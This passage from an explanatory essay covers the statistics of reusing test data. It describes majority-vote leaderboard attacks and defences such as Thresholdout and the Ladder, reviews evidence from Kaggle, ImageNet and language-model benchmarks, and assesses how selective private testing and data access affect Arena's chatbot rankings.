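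The vote's true accuracy is 50%, because random guesses contain no information about new items. Each kept list happened to beat chance slightly on this holdout set, and the vote adds up these small advantages while most of the lists' independent mistakes cancel out.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority of the winners | Majority with losers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% | 53.2% |
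| 400 | 51.5% | 54.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 58.9% | 62.5% |
| 6,400 | 51.9% | 67.4% | 73.8% |

The gain is about 0.23 × √(k/n) with only the winners and 0.32 × √(k/n) with the losers reversed, as long as it is small. Quadrupling the number of lists therefore doubles the gain, while the best single list barely improves.

Reporting scores less precisely does not necessarily prevent this. Blum and Hardt's result holds even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. The participant also doesn't need to know which items determine the public score. In their simulation, each list had 12,000 answers, and only 4,000 of them counted toward that score. The combined list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000.

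All of the overfitting in this attack comes from the final list, the only submission that depends on earlier scores. The participant could have written the 400 random lists in advance. If the organizer had split the holdout set in two and scored the final list on the unused half, it would have scored near 50%. The formula for fixed submissions implies that scores on each half of 5,000 items would have been accurate to about 3.1 points.

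This is why *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) emphasizes the number of rounds, where a round is a batch of questions the analyst asks before seeing the results. If an organizer knows there will be at most r rounds, they can use a new part of the data for each one, and the error grows like √(r log k / n). But the organizer of a public leaderboard rarely knows which submissions depend on earlier results, and in the worst case every submission is its own round.

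### An ordinary analysis that overfits

Few participants would submit random guesses, but common ways of building a model can have the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who uses the holdout set to decide which variables to trust.

They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 records each. Every record had 10,000 numerical attributes and one of two labels, all drawn at random, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst calculated each attribute's correlation with the label in each set, then kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were each at least one standard deviation from zero. From these, the analyst took up to 500 with the largest correlations in the training set and predicted the label by a vote among them.

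With 500 attributes, the resulting model appeared more than 63% accurate on both the training and holdout sets, but its true accuracy, measured on new data, was 50%. Dwork and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times, and the results varied little.

The majority vote is 63.3% accurate because each chosen attribute leans slightly towards the right label. A normal variable that exceeds one standard deviation averages 1.53 standard deviations. A correlation's standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so each attribute leans by 0.0153 of its own standard deviation. Across 500 attributes, this adds up to 7.6, compared with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, for their total. The total is therefore 0.34 standard deviations above zero on average, so it falls on the right side of zero 63.3% of the time.

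Checking on separate data that a correlation is real would be good practice if the analyst then measured the finished model on a third set. The error comes from using the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to measure the result. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data in different ways, does not solve the problem if the analyst uses the same data for both purposes.

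### The reusable holdout

Collecting new data for every measurement would prevent this kind of overfitting, but it is expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead place a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst has full access to the training set but can learn about the holdout set only by asking Thresholdout for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy. The organizer chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. For each question, the program takes these steps:

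1. If the budget has run out, it stops answering.
2. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two averages differ by more than this noisy threshold.
4. If they do not, it returns the training average and leaves the budget unchanged.
5. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus new noise and reduces the budget by one.

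Suppose the threshold is 4 points, and ignore the noise. If a model scores 52% on the training set and 50% on the holdout set, the analyst gets back 52%, learns only that the two scores are close, and uses none of the budget. If the model scores 63% on the training set and 50% on the holdout set, the training score is misleading, so the analyst gets back about 50% and the budget falls by one.

All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large values exponentially unlikely. The program adds noise with a mean size of σ to each holdout average it reports. It adds two noise values to the threshold, one with a mean size of 2σ that is redrawn only when the budget falls, and one with a mean size of 4σ that is redrawn for every question. Without noise in the threshold, an analyst could adjust a question until the answer depended on a single record,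 and learn about that record from whether the program returned the training average.

The noise makes Thresholdout differentially private. Computer scientists introduced differential privacy to protect individuals in a database. It limits how much any one person's data can change what a program outputs. A program is ε-differentially private if changing one record never multiplies the probability of any output by more than e^ε. For small ε, this is a change of about 100 × ε percent. A weaker version lets the probability exceed this limit by a small amount δ.

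A thought experiment explains why a limit on the influence of each record also prevents overfitting. Suppose a program examines the holdout set and then produces a model, with ε equal to 0.01. Replace one randomly chosen record with a new one from the same population. The program is now almost as likely as before to produce any given model, so the model is almost as likely as before to be right about the removed record. But the model was built without that record, so for this model it is like any other record in the population. On average, then,

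accuracy on the holdout set ≤ e^ε × true accuracy

If the true accuracy is 50%, the average holdout accuracy is at most 50.5%. This argument bounds only the average, but further theorems show that large errors are also unlikely in any single case.

The majority vote works because exact scores lack this property. If a random list is right on 5,001 of the 10,000 items, replacing one of those items can move the list from the kept lists to the discarded ones.

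Statisticians had long known that stable procedures, whose results change little when one data point changes, do not overfit. The 2017 survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* explains that differential privacy adds two properties. Anything an analyst calculates from private answers remains private, and a sequence of private steps is itself private, with a total ε no greater than the sum of the steps' individual ε values. A guarantee about the program that answers questions therefore extends to everything the analyst builds from those answers, including later questions.

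Adding more noise reduces the privacy loss, ε. Changing one of n records can change an average of values between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n, so adding Laplace noise with an average size of σ gives an ε of 1/(σn). With 10,000 records and noise of one percentage point, ε is 0.01. Over k answers, the total ε grows roughly like √k instead of k if one allows a small δ.

These two facts give the error rate for a program that adds noise to every answer. The noise makes each answer wrong by about σ, and the possible overfitting is about √k / (σn). More noise increases the first error and reduces the second. They are equal when σ is k^(1/4) / √n, so the total error grows at about that rate, up to logarithmic factors. This is much slower than the √(k/n) growth possible with exact scores. To double the error, an analyst has to ask sixteen times as many questions, compared with four times as many when the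 scores are exact.

Thresholdout improves on this further, because its total ε is at most 2B/(σn), which depends on the budget but not on the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold and noise level, all its answers are probably within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of records this takes grows like

(log m / τ²) × the smaller of B and about √B

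where m is the number of questions. The first factor is what m questions fixed in advance would need, and the second is the price of adaptivity. The number of questions can therefore be exponentially large in n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits stays well below n².

However, the proven guarantee requires far too much data for realistic tests. To answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, an organizer would need about 69 million holdout records under the theorem's formula. The number is so large because the proof uses very little noise compared with the tolerance, so it takes a great deal of data to protect each record.

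Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments, with a threshold of 4 points, a tolerance parameter of 1 point and normally distributed noise. When they repeated the random-label simulation with these settings, the analyst's model no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and Thresholdout's reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second simulation, they made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, and the analyst still found a good model, so Thresholdout had not hidden the real pattern. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one way of analyzing data, and the proof does not apply at these settings.

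The same paper offers a simpler method for small budgets, called SparseValidate. The analyst asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's holdout accuracy is more than 4 points below its training accuracy, and the program stops after a budget of B yes answers. It needs no noise because the answers contain so little information. With 1,000 questions and at most ten yes answers, there are fewer than 10^30 possible sequences of answers. The union bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so with 10,000 records it guarantees that the holdout accuracy of every model the analyst asks about is within about 6 points of its true accuracy. However, the budget can grow only in proportion to n, while Thresholdout's can grow almost as fast as n².

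### The Ladder

Running a leaderboard is easier than answering every question an analyst might ask, because readers mostly want to know how good each participant's best model is. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder method for this purpose. It compares each new submission's score with the participant's best reported score so far. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score.

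Suppose the margin is 1 point and the best reported score is 70%. If the next submission scores 70.8%, the participant sees 70% again. If it scores 71.4%, the reported score rises to 71%.

The proof counts the possible histories of feedback. With a margin of η, the reported score can rise only about 1/η times. A history consists of the times of these rises and the score after each one, so the number of histories grows like a power of k, where k is the number of submissions. If participants learned whether each submission had beaten 50%, it would grow like 2^k. Applying the union bound to the smaller number of histories gives a much tighter bound. A smaller margin makes the reported score more precise but reveals more information, and the best compromise is a margin proportional to about n^(−1/3).

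The guarantee concerns what Blum and Hardt call leaderboard error. This is the largest gap, at any time, between the reported score and the highest true accuracy among the submissions so far. With high probability it is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Like Thresholdout's guarantee, the Ladder's is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 items and 400 submissions, the theorem shows only that the error is at most about 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder's advantage appears with many submissions, because the limit rises to only about 19 points for a million of them. With exact scores, the majority vote would appear 79% accurate after just 10,000 random lists. With a million items, the Ladder's limit for 400 submissions falls to about 3.5 points.

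The Ladder performed much better than this in simulations. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin by requiring a new submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. They also strengthened the attack by having the participant combine only the lists that had raised the reported score. The resulting error was no larger than expected from the best of the same number of random lists. Each time a list raises the score, the next improvement becomes harder, so only about log k of the random lists produce any feedback. The method ranked real submissions from a Kaggle competition in nearly the same order as Kaggle did.

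The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so a participant whose submission doesn't beat that score by the required margin learns almost nothing about how good the submission is. A real improvement of half a point may not register. The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed for a given error grow in proportion to the number of accounts, so eight accounts roughly double the guaranteed error. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this assumption by running one copy of the Ladder for each rank on the board instead of one for each team.

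Hardt's later version, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported score. He uses the connection between differential privacy and overfitting to prove that its error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

This improvement requires the noise, because Hardt proves that no leaderboard can beat the older rate if every new score it reports is close to the measured one. The proof suggests a way to attack the original Ladder. Random lists of answers soon stop beating the best score, so they produce no more feedback. But a participant who is sure of some answers can get them wrong on purpose at first and correct a few more in each submission. The submissions then keep improving, so the Ladder keeps reporting scores.

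In Hardt's simulations, noise with three times the standard deviation of a random list's score mostly neutralized the majority vote. With 10,000 items, that noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and reduces the combined list's apparent accuracy from 56.3% to 52.0%. The participant could get back to 56.3% with ten times as many lists, so noise slows the attack but does not prevent it.

The table shows how these error rates change as submissions and data increase from 400 submissions and 10,000 items. The rates omit constant factors, so the table shows how the error changes but not how large it is.

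| Method | Error grows like | With 100 times the submissions | With 100 times the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, submissions fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 1.3 times as large | 10 times smaller |
| Exact scores, adaptive submissions | √(k/n) | 10 times as large | 10 times smaller |
| Noise in every answer | k^(1/4) / √n | 3.2 times as large | 10 times smaller |
| Ladder, best score only | (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) | 1.1 times as large | 4.2 times smaller |
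| Shaky Ladder, best score only | about n^(−0.4), with logarithms of k and n | 1.3 times as large | 6.0 times smaller |

Hardt conjectures that a leaderboard's error could shrink at a rate of n^(−1/2), which would make adaptive submissions hardly more harmful than fixed ones. Proving this would be difficult. He shows that any leaderboard more accurate than the Shaky Ladder would also provide a better way to answer a small number of general adaptive questions, and researchers had not found such a method.

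### How many adaptive questions a sample can answer

The rate for noisy answers, k^(1/4) / √n, reaches 1 when k is about n², and the answers become useless. This is close to a fundamental limit for all fast methods, not just those that add noise.

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved the first result of this kind, that no efficient method can use a sample of n records to accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions. The same sample can answer exponentially many questions if the analyst has to fix them in advance. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n². Efficient methods can answer nearly that many, so the limit can't be lowered much further. Both proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions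 exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

In the proofs, an analyst uses the answers to work out which records are in the sample. The method comes from digital watermarking. A film company can give each customer a copy with a different pattern of marks, designed so that an illegal copy identifies at least one of the customers who made it, even if several mixed their copies. Hardt and Ullman's analyst treats the records in the sample like those customers. The questions assign each possible record a pattern of yeses and noes, and accurate answers reveal a record whose pattern contributed to them. The patterns are encrypted so that the answering method can read them only for records in the sample.

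Finding one record takes about n² questions, and repeating this for all n records in the sample takes about n³. Steinke and Ullman designed patterns that adjust after each discovery and recover nearly all the records with about n² questions in total. The analyst can then use the recovered records to ask a question whose answer is yes for almost all of the sample but almost none of the population.

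More computing power helps only with some kinds of data. If each record has enough attributes, about n², Steinke and Ullman's limit applies even to a method with unlimited computing time. If the number of possible records is smaller, slow methods can answer exponentially many adaptive questions. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) shows that the best known of these methods are close to optimal if their answers must match the sample as well as the population. The required sample size grows like 1/α³, where α is the permitted error, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for questions fixed in advance. The paper leaves open whether a method could do better if its answers had to match only the population.

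Randomness is also necessary in the hardest case, where the analyst has unlimited computing power. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an analyst can defeat any method that uses no random noise by asking about n log n questions. The analyst simulates how the method would respond with every possible sample and chooses a question whose answer rules out a fixed share of them. Repeating this soon leaves only the real sample. Against an analyst with an ordinary computer, a method without true randomness can still answer about n² questions, because it can generate numbers that the analyst cannot distinguish from random ones.

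The Ladder can accept far more than n² submissions without contradicting these results, even though it uses no randomness. The hardness results apply to methods that must answer every question accurately, but the Ladder does not give most submissions an accurate score of their own.

All these limits describe the worst case. In the original proofs, the analyst knows the whole population but not which records were sampled, and tries to make the answers wrong. According to Cohen and colleagues, later work found a limit of about n² even when someone else chooses the population, so the analyst's inside knowledge is not essential. But the analyst still has to choose questions to expose the sample, which someone trying to build a better model would not normally do. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason that ordinary reuse may cause less overfitting. People who use a holdout set only to check whether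 their latest model clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

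## Whether the theory applies to leaderboards that collect new votes

The theory of test-set reuse assumes that every submission is scored on the same fixed holdout set. Arena scores each variant on the prompts visitors type and the votes they cast while that variant is in battles, so two variants tested a month apart get almost entirely different data.

The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes data reuse as an interaction between two parties. One proposes models, and the other holds the data and returns an estimate of how well each model performs. On Arena, the provider proposes model variants and the operator returns scores.

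| In the theory | On a fixed test | On Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All items of the same kind | All battles that Arena's visitors might start |
| Holdout set | One set of items for every submission | The votes on one variant's battles, new for each variant |
| Question | How accurate is this model? | How strong is this variant? |
| Answer | A score, exact or rounded | An Arena score with an interval, and a sample of the votes |

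### Why luck does not build up

Suppose a provider tests a variant, studies its score and builds a second variant in response. The second variant depends on the first one's votes but not on its own votes, which nobody has cast yet. Given everything that happened earlier, the second variant is a fixed model and its votes are a new random sample. Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the error in its score as if the provider had chosen the variant in advance.

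The same argument covers every later variant. The union bound then has one term for each variant the provider actually tested, and none for variants it might have built after different results. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, all 27 measured win rates are within 3.4 percentage points of the true ones with 95% confidence, however the provider used the earlier scores. This takes 81,000 votes instead of 3,000. The error grows like √(log k / n), where k is the number of variants and n is the number of votes for each.

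The majority-vote attack depends on the operator reusing stored items. Suppose an operator judged every variant on the same 3,000 items, and each variant won or lost each item at random. A provider could reverse the variants that scored below half, then combine all the variants by majority vote, and the result would appear much stronger than any of them. If the operator collected fresh votes instead, the combination would score no better than average, and the provider could gain only by publishing the highest single score.

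| Random variants | Majority vote on the same 3,000 items | Best single score with 3,000 fresh votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 21 points too high | 13 points too high |
| 400 | 81 points too high | 19 points too high |
| 1,600 | 164 points too high | 21 points too high |

This supports a large part of Arena's defence. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that selection bias grows only logarithmically with the number of variants. That remains true even when a provider adapts each variant to the last result, the practice that makes a fixed test set unreliable.

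Repeated rounds of testing don't change this. Suppose a provider builds two new variants from the previous winner in each round, and each variant gets 3,000 new votes. The variants' true scores vary around the previous winner's with a standard deviation of 5 points. Choosing the higher scorer gains about 1.7 real points per round, or about 17 points over ten rounds. The last winner's measured score is only about 2.8 points too high, because it includes luck from the final round alone. On a reused test set, some earlier luck could carry over, since a variant that resembles a lucky predecessor would tend to get the same items right.

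The 17 points are real only in the sense that new Arena voters would confirm them. They may reflect taste, quality or both. The theory of reuse concerns the gap between a sample and its population, so it can't be used to judge whether Arena's voters are the right population.

### What a provider can learn from a score

A score with a wide interval doesn't reliably show small improvements. With 3,000 votes for each variant, a variant that is truly 5 points better than another scores higher only 71% of the time, while one that is 20 points better does so 99% of the time. Establishing a 5-point lead takes about 37,000 votes for each variant. A provider can therefore use private testing to reject a clearly worse candidate, but it can't be confident that a minor change to the training data helped.

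Scores for individual topics are noisier than the overall score. If 3,000 votes are divided evenly among ten topics, each topic score has a standard error of about 20 points. Even if the variant is equally good at every topic, its highest topic score will typically be about 31 points above its average, and its lowest about 31 points below. A provider that tries to fix the apparent weakness may be responding to chance.

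The overall score also doesn't show why a model lost, so a provider can learn more from the prompts and votes themselves. Under the mid-2025 policy, Arena could share up to 20% of an unreleased model's votes, or up to 600 if the model had 3,000. Singh and colleagues point out that a provider running the model on its own service also receives every prompt sent to it. The prompts show what Arena's visitors ask for, and the votes show which answers they like. Training on this information can raise the model's true score, so new votes will not reverse the gain.

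### Where providers reuse old data

Most development happens off the platform because collecting new votes for every experiment would be too slow. There, the provider tests many versions on the same stored data, so the theory applies again.

An old vote can't score a new variant directly, because it compares two answers from other models. The provider needs a substitute for the voter, which can be an AI judge or a reward model (a model trained on past votes to predict which answer people would prefer). Once the prompts and the substitute are fixed, the provider has a fixed test set.

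ArenaHard is one such set. Arena's researchers selected 500 difficult English prompts from the platform, and an AI judge compares a model's answers to them with those of another model. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% with Arena's human rankings, so providers have good reason to test variants on it before submitting them to Arena. But a win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If a provider tried 100 equally good variants with independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear 5.6 points too strong. Combining 100 random variants by majority vote could add 14 points. Ordinary use should inflate scores less, because real variants share many errors and nobody builds them at random, but 500 prompts still leave little margin for overfitting.

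Released vote datasets cause a similar problem. A developer might train a reward model on most of the votes and hold out the rest to test its predictions. The first test is fair, but if the developer keeps changing the reward model until it does well on the held-out votes, its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on new votes.

Training a chatbot against a reward model reuses votes far more than comparing finished variants does. The reward model scores answers over and over, and training adjusts the chatbot towards whatever scores well. If the reward model learned from too few votes that people like a certain phrase, the chatbot can learn to use that phrase everywhere, which will raise its predicted score even if people dislike the result.

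None of this directly inflates a score on Arena, because new voters still judge the finished variant. A provider that has overfitted to ArenaHard or to its own reward model will score lower on Arena than it expected. It may mislead its customers, though, if it publishes the ArenaHard result as evidence of quality.

Recurring prompts, however, bring old data into the live battles. Singh and colleagues found that some prompts from one month return word for word in the next. The votes on them are new, but a provider may already have trained on the prompts. Suppose 7% of a variant's battles use such prompts, and training on them raises its win rate in those battles from 50% to 60%. Its overall win rate would rise by 0.7 percentage points, adding about 5 Arena points to its score.

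Whether those 5 points are overfitting in the theory's sense depends on how long visitors keep submitting the same prompts. If they ask the same riddle every month, it belongs to the population and a good answer raises the true score. The gain will persist as more votes come in, even though it may be useless to anyone who never asks that riddle. If the riddle was popular for only a few weeks, the advantage will shrink as other prompts replace it.

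### What happened to ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

The worst-case results would predict serious overfitting to the fixed test sets that researchers reused most in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled images that had each been studied intensely for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, followed the original labeling instructions, and tested a decade's worth of published models.

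Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The pattern across models suggests that years of tuning to the old test sets did not cause the drop. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, yet they lost the least accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

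| ImageNet model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built new test sets that differed in how often paid workers had matched the images to their labels. For the original images, the average rate was 71%. Models scored about 12 points lower on a new set with a rate of 73%, but about 2 points higher on one with a rate of 93%. Small differences in how people choose the images can therefore account for the whole drop.

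The experiment can't rule out overfitting that causes about the same drop in accuracy for every model. Detecting it would require new images from exactly the same population as the old ones, which Recht and colleagues could not guarantee.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, comes close to providing such data. It divides each test set into a public part, whose scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Participants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which items are in which part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

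Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, public and private accuracy differed by at most 2 points on average, and public accuracy was higher about as often as private accuracy. Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had very small test sets, data from only a few people, or a non-random split between public and private parts. Among the top 10% of submissions, they found some signs of mild overfitting, typically of less than one point.

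Results in one speech-recognition competition were far from the worst case. Participants made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public items. If the items had been yes-or-no questions and one person had combined that many random guesses by majority vote, the result would have appeared about 99% accurate. The top submissions' actual public and private scores differed by only about one point, and the private scores tended to be higher. Blum and Hardt saw a similar pattern in a photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions, where the leading entries did slightly better on the private data.

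Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 10,000 test items as protection against adaptive overfitting. ArenaHard has a twentieth of that number.

Their study covers scores and deliberately leaves out changes in rank, which chance alone can cause when many entries are nearly tied. Small amounts of overfitting can also change ranks. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which produced a sharp peak in the public score but not in the private one.

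### Why similar models overfit less

Researchers did choose models by their test scores, so the lack of serious overfitting needs an explanation. Part of it may be that the models make many of the same mistakes. If two models get the same images right, they benefit from the same luck, so testing the second gives its developer little chance of a luckier score.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared the errors of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. For models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, this agreement implies a correlation of about 0.59 between their errors. By the formula for correlated errors, luck then raises the best score by 36% less than it would for independent models.

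Similarity between models also increases the number of them a test set can reliably measure. With 50,000 images, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, with at most a 5% risk that any score is off by more than one point. Mania and colleagues prove that the observed similarity allows about four times as many. If all the models also got the easy images right and made independent mistakes on the rest, the number would be about 100 million. Real models don't fit that assumption exactly, but they probably overlap even more than it implies.

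Automated searches for better models also produced similar models. In one adaptive search on CIFAR-10, randomly chosen candidates agreed on 97.5% of the images. Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. Recht and colleagues also mention Blum and Hardt's idea that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best.

Arena gets much less of this protection because even identical copies of a model are tested on different prompts and judged by different voters. Fresh votes prevent luck from accumulating over many rounds, but they also give each copy a separate chance of scoring high by luck.

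### What language-model benchmarks add

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies predate today's chatbots, but more recent work partly confirms them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models on benchmark questions and on reworded versions. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, although the benchmarks may overstate what the models can do.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks, trying 30 combinations of settings per run. In each run, they chose one model by its score on validation data and another by its score on the test data. Choosing on the test data inflated the scores on every task, but the effect was usually small compared with other sources of random variation,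 such as how they divided the data.

The rankings hardly changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test data. But they warn that it is unfair to compare models tuned this way with models tuned on validation data. Private testing on Arena creates the same unfairness when one provider uses votes to choose among 27 variants and another enters a single model.

Contamination is a more serious problem for fixed language tests than it was for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular public test. People found the two sets about equally hard and could barely tell them apart. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading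 models of the time did little or no worse.

The models that lost more accuracy also tended to reproduce the old problems more readily, which suggests that some had partly memorized them. A loss that affects only some model families can change a ranking, unlike the fairly even drop on ImageNet. In an extreme case, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a small, outdated GPT-2 model scored 96.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after it was deliberately overfitted to public test data. The best model on the official leaderboard scored 80.9%. Arena's new prompts protect well against this kind of memorization.

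Modern benchmarks also report many scores instead of one. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that this can undo the Ladder's protection. The Ladder needs little data because few submissions beat the best score so far. When users can weight several criteria as they like, a submission can be best in many ways, so many more submissions reveal something about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the data needed in the worst case grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is on the order of log k, the data needed grows like √k, the same rate as when an organizer has to answer every adaptive question accurately.

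The experiments used stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attack submitted thousands of random rules for deciding which of two models should answer each question, then combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when a rule set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a rule's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all of them and better on one.

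On HELM Lite, which covers ten kinds of task, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions in 0.8% of trials with record scores alone and in 99.2% with the task scores. Across all four benchmarks, the average rates were 48.5% and 95.2%. The combination never ranked first in any trial on questions the researchers had held back, so new data exposed the attack every time. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes anything similar.

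### Whether the ImageNet result reassures about Arena

ImageNet's rankings survived a decade of reuse, and Arena's fresh votes give it a stronger defence against reuse than ImageNet had. But this doesn't show that Arena's rankings are safe, because the main complaint against Arena is selective disclosure, which the ImageNet study can't settle.

Incentives are one difference. Allouah and Duchi note that the commercial stakes of language-model rankings give developers a reason to game them. But some Kaggle competitions offered prize money, so high stakes alone don't produce overfitting. The rules matter more than the stakes. Kaggle awards its prizes based on private data, so a participant who overfits to the public scores gains nothing and may lose. A provider on Arena can benefit from a lucky score as soon as it appears, and new votes correct it only gradually.

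Outsiders also know much less about Arena than about Kaggle. Kaggle released the public and private scores for every submission, so Roelofs and colleagues could compare them. No comparable record exists for private variants on Arena, so nobody outside the company can check how far the winners' scores fell after release.

The gaps between models are also smaller on Arena. ImageNet's rankings held up well across models whose accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, but less well at the very top. The model that ranked first on the old images fell to third on the new ones, and the fourth-place model, which had been 0.4 percentage points behind it, rose to first. Neighboring models near the top of Arena are typically only a few rating points apart, which is often less than luck can add to the score of the best of 27 variants. ImageNet's record is therefore a reason to trust Arena's ranking of models that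 are far apart, but not its order among the top few.

Even the broader stability may not carry over to tests that combine many skills. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* explains that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the leaders, and that a worse model may rank higher because it has had more practice at the test task. One remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. The institute lists a 2026 paper on this method, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, which starts from the finding that benchmarks often contradict each other even when they are meant to measure similar skills. Arena can't easily apply this remedy because many of its models are closed and it has to test them as their providers supply them.

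## Training models to please the leaderboard's voters

A provider that knows what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they prefer can train its next model accordingly. New votes won't reverse the resulting gain, even if much of it comes from matching voters' taste. The size of the gain depends partly on how much data the provider gets and how closely future prompts resemble it.

### Who gets the data

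A provider that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives, but not the rival's answer or the vote. It depends on Arena for those, and can request them for 20% of its battles. A provider whose model runs on another company's servers has only the data from the 20% of its battles it can request and whatever Arena publishes.

Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's servers logged 567,319 entries from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Arena separately gave Cohere 43,729 battles, including the full conversations, from the year to March 2025. The researchers also combined about two million published votes, but 90% of those didn't include the prompts or answers.

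"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated how much data each provider had received by counting the battles its public models had appeared in. OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% of the total and Google's for 19.2%. Arena had collected about three million votes by then, and each battle sends the visitor's prompt to two models, so these shares correspond to roughly 1.2 million prompts for each company. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories, including the Allen Institute for AI and Stanford.

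These shares are approximate. They count every battle as data the provider received, which is reasonable for OpenAI and Google but overstates the data collected by a company whose models run on someone else's servers. They also leave out private variants, whose battles Arena removed from its published statistics, so they probably understate how much data the heaviest testers collected.

Arena objected to a related figure, the share of open models on the leaderboard. It said that the researchers had put this at 8.8%, while its own statistics of 27 April 2025 showed 40.9%. The lower figure covers only models under permissive open-source licenses, while Arena's also includes "open-weight" models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download but under more restrictive licenses. The revised paper reports both groups, which together come to 38.6%.

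| Type of model | Models | Estimated share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | about 120 | 61.4% | 0.51% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model thus received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. Arena was right that the 8.8% figure was misleading about open models as a whole. But its correction doesn't address the complaint that a few companies get most of the data, since Meta is one of those companies and its models are open-weight.

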